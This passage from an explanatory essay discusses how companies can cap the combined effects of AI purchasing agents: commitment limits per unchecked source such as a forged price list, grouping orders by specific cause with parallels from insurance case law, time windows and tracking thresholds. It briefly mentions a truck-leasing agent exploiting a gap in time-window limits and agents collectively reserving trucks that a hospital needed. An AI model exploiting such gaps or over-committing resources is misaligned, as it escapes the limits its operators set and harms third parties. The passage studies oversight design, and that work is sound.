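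A better approach is to cap the total that the agents commit based on any one unchecked source. If the cap were $60,000, the third agent to try to place a $25,000 order based on the forged price list would have to ask first, because its order would bring the total to $75,000. The company would then have $50,000 at risk instead of $125,000. Orders based on other sources would go ahead as usual.

The company should apply this cap to all its agents together, including those on a different model. Using two models is worthwhile, because one may notice a forgery the other misses. But the evidence does not support doubling the cap just because a different company built the second model.

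Agents that belong to different companies should not share a spending cap just because they run on the same model. If they did, one customer's large order could block thousands of unrelated orders, the same problem as grouping all the apple growers in a valley. The model's developer is better placed to deal with a mistake the agents share, by warning customers and correcting the model once someone finds it.

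### If everything is connected

All these rules face the objection that effects link almost everything. Every order an agent places uses the same company's money, comes from the same model and depends on the same economy. If any shared cause were enough to link orders, all the company's orders would form one group. The purchasing agent with $10,000 of open orders at each of 40 sellers would then need approval for every order after the second.

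Judges have seen the same danger. Toulson observed that if insurers could join all claims from similar mistakes in different settings, the scope for grouping would be "so wide as to be almost limitless". Another judge, quoted by Waksman, pointed out that once a weak causal link is enough, one can trace the causes of causes back without limit.

One answer is to group acts only when they share a cause specific to them. "The agent uses this model" explains all 40 orders, so it does not distinguish among them. "The agent misread this price list" might explain only six. A company can test a proposed cause by checking whether there are orders it would not explain. If it would explain every order, the cap on total commitments should cover it.

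People can describe the same cause more or less broadly, which is the weakness of this answer. One English judge found "poor initial design" too broad, but the Court of Appeal accepted one surgeon's conduct over 14 years as narrow enough. A company cannot have lawyers argue about each order, so it should choose a few kinds of cause in advance, such as one instruction, one project or one source document, and have the agent record them. Some real links will then go uncounted, but two people applying the rule will usually get the same total.

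A time window also keeps groups small. It suits effects that fade, such as a burst of orders that briefly overloads a warehouse. For effects that last, it leaves the gap that the slow truck-leasing agent exploited.

The company could also save a great deal of work by setting a minimum size for what it tracks, since most orders are small. The minimum should apply to the group's total effect, not to each order. If the company ignored every order under $100, it would miss all 60 truck deposits of $50. It might instead decide that fewer than six trucks ordered on one instruction never matter, however it pays for them, and start tracking at the sixth.

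Together, the three limits make the truck case manageable. Reservations made under the same instruction count together, each counts for as long as the truck is unavailable to others, and the agent has to ask before it reserves an eleventh truck. But this works only if someone at the company has already realised that trucks are worth counting. A cap on effects covers only the effects the company has listed, and an agent can cause many kinds of harm that nobody has thought to measure.

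A company also can't count what other companies' agents do. If six companies each let their agents reserve ten trucks before the heatwave, all six are within their caps, but the hospital still has no way to move its vaccines. Only someone who sees all the bookings, such as the operator of a haulage marketplace, could enforce a limit on the total.
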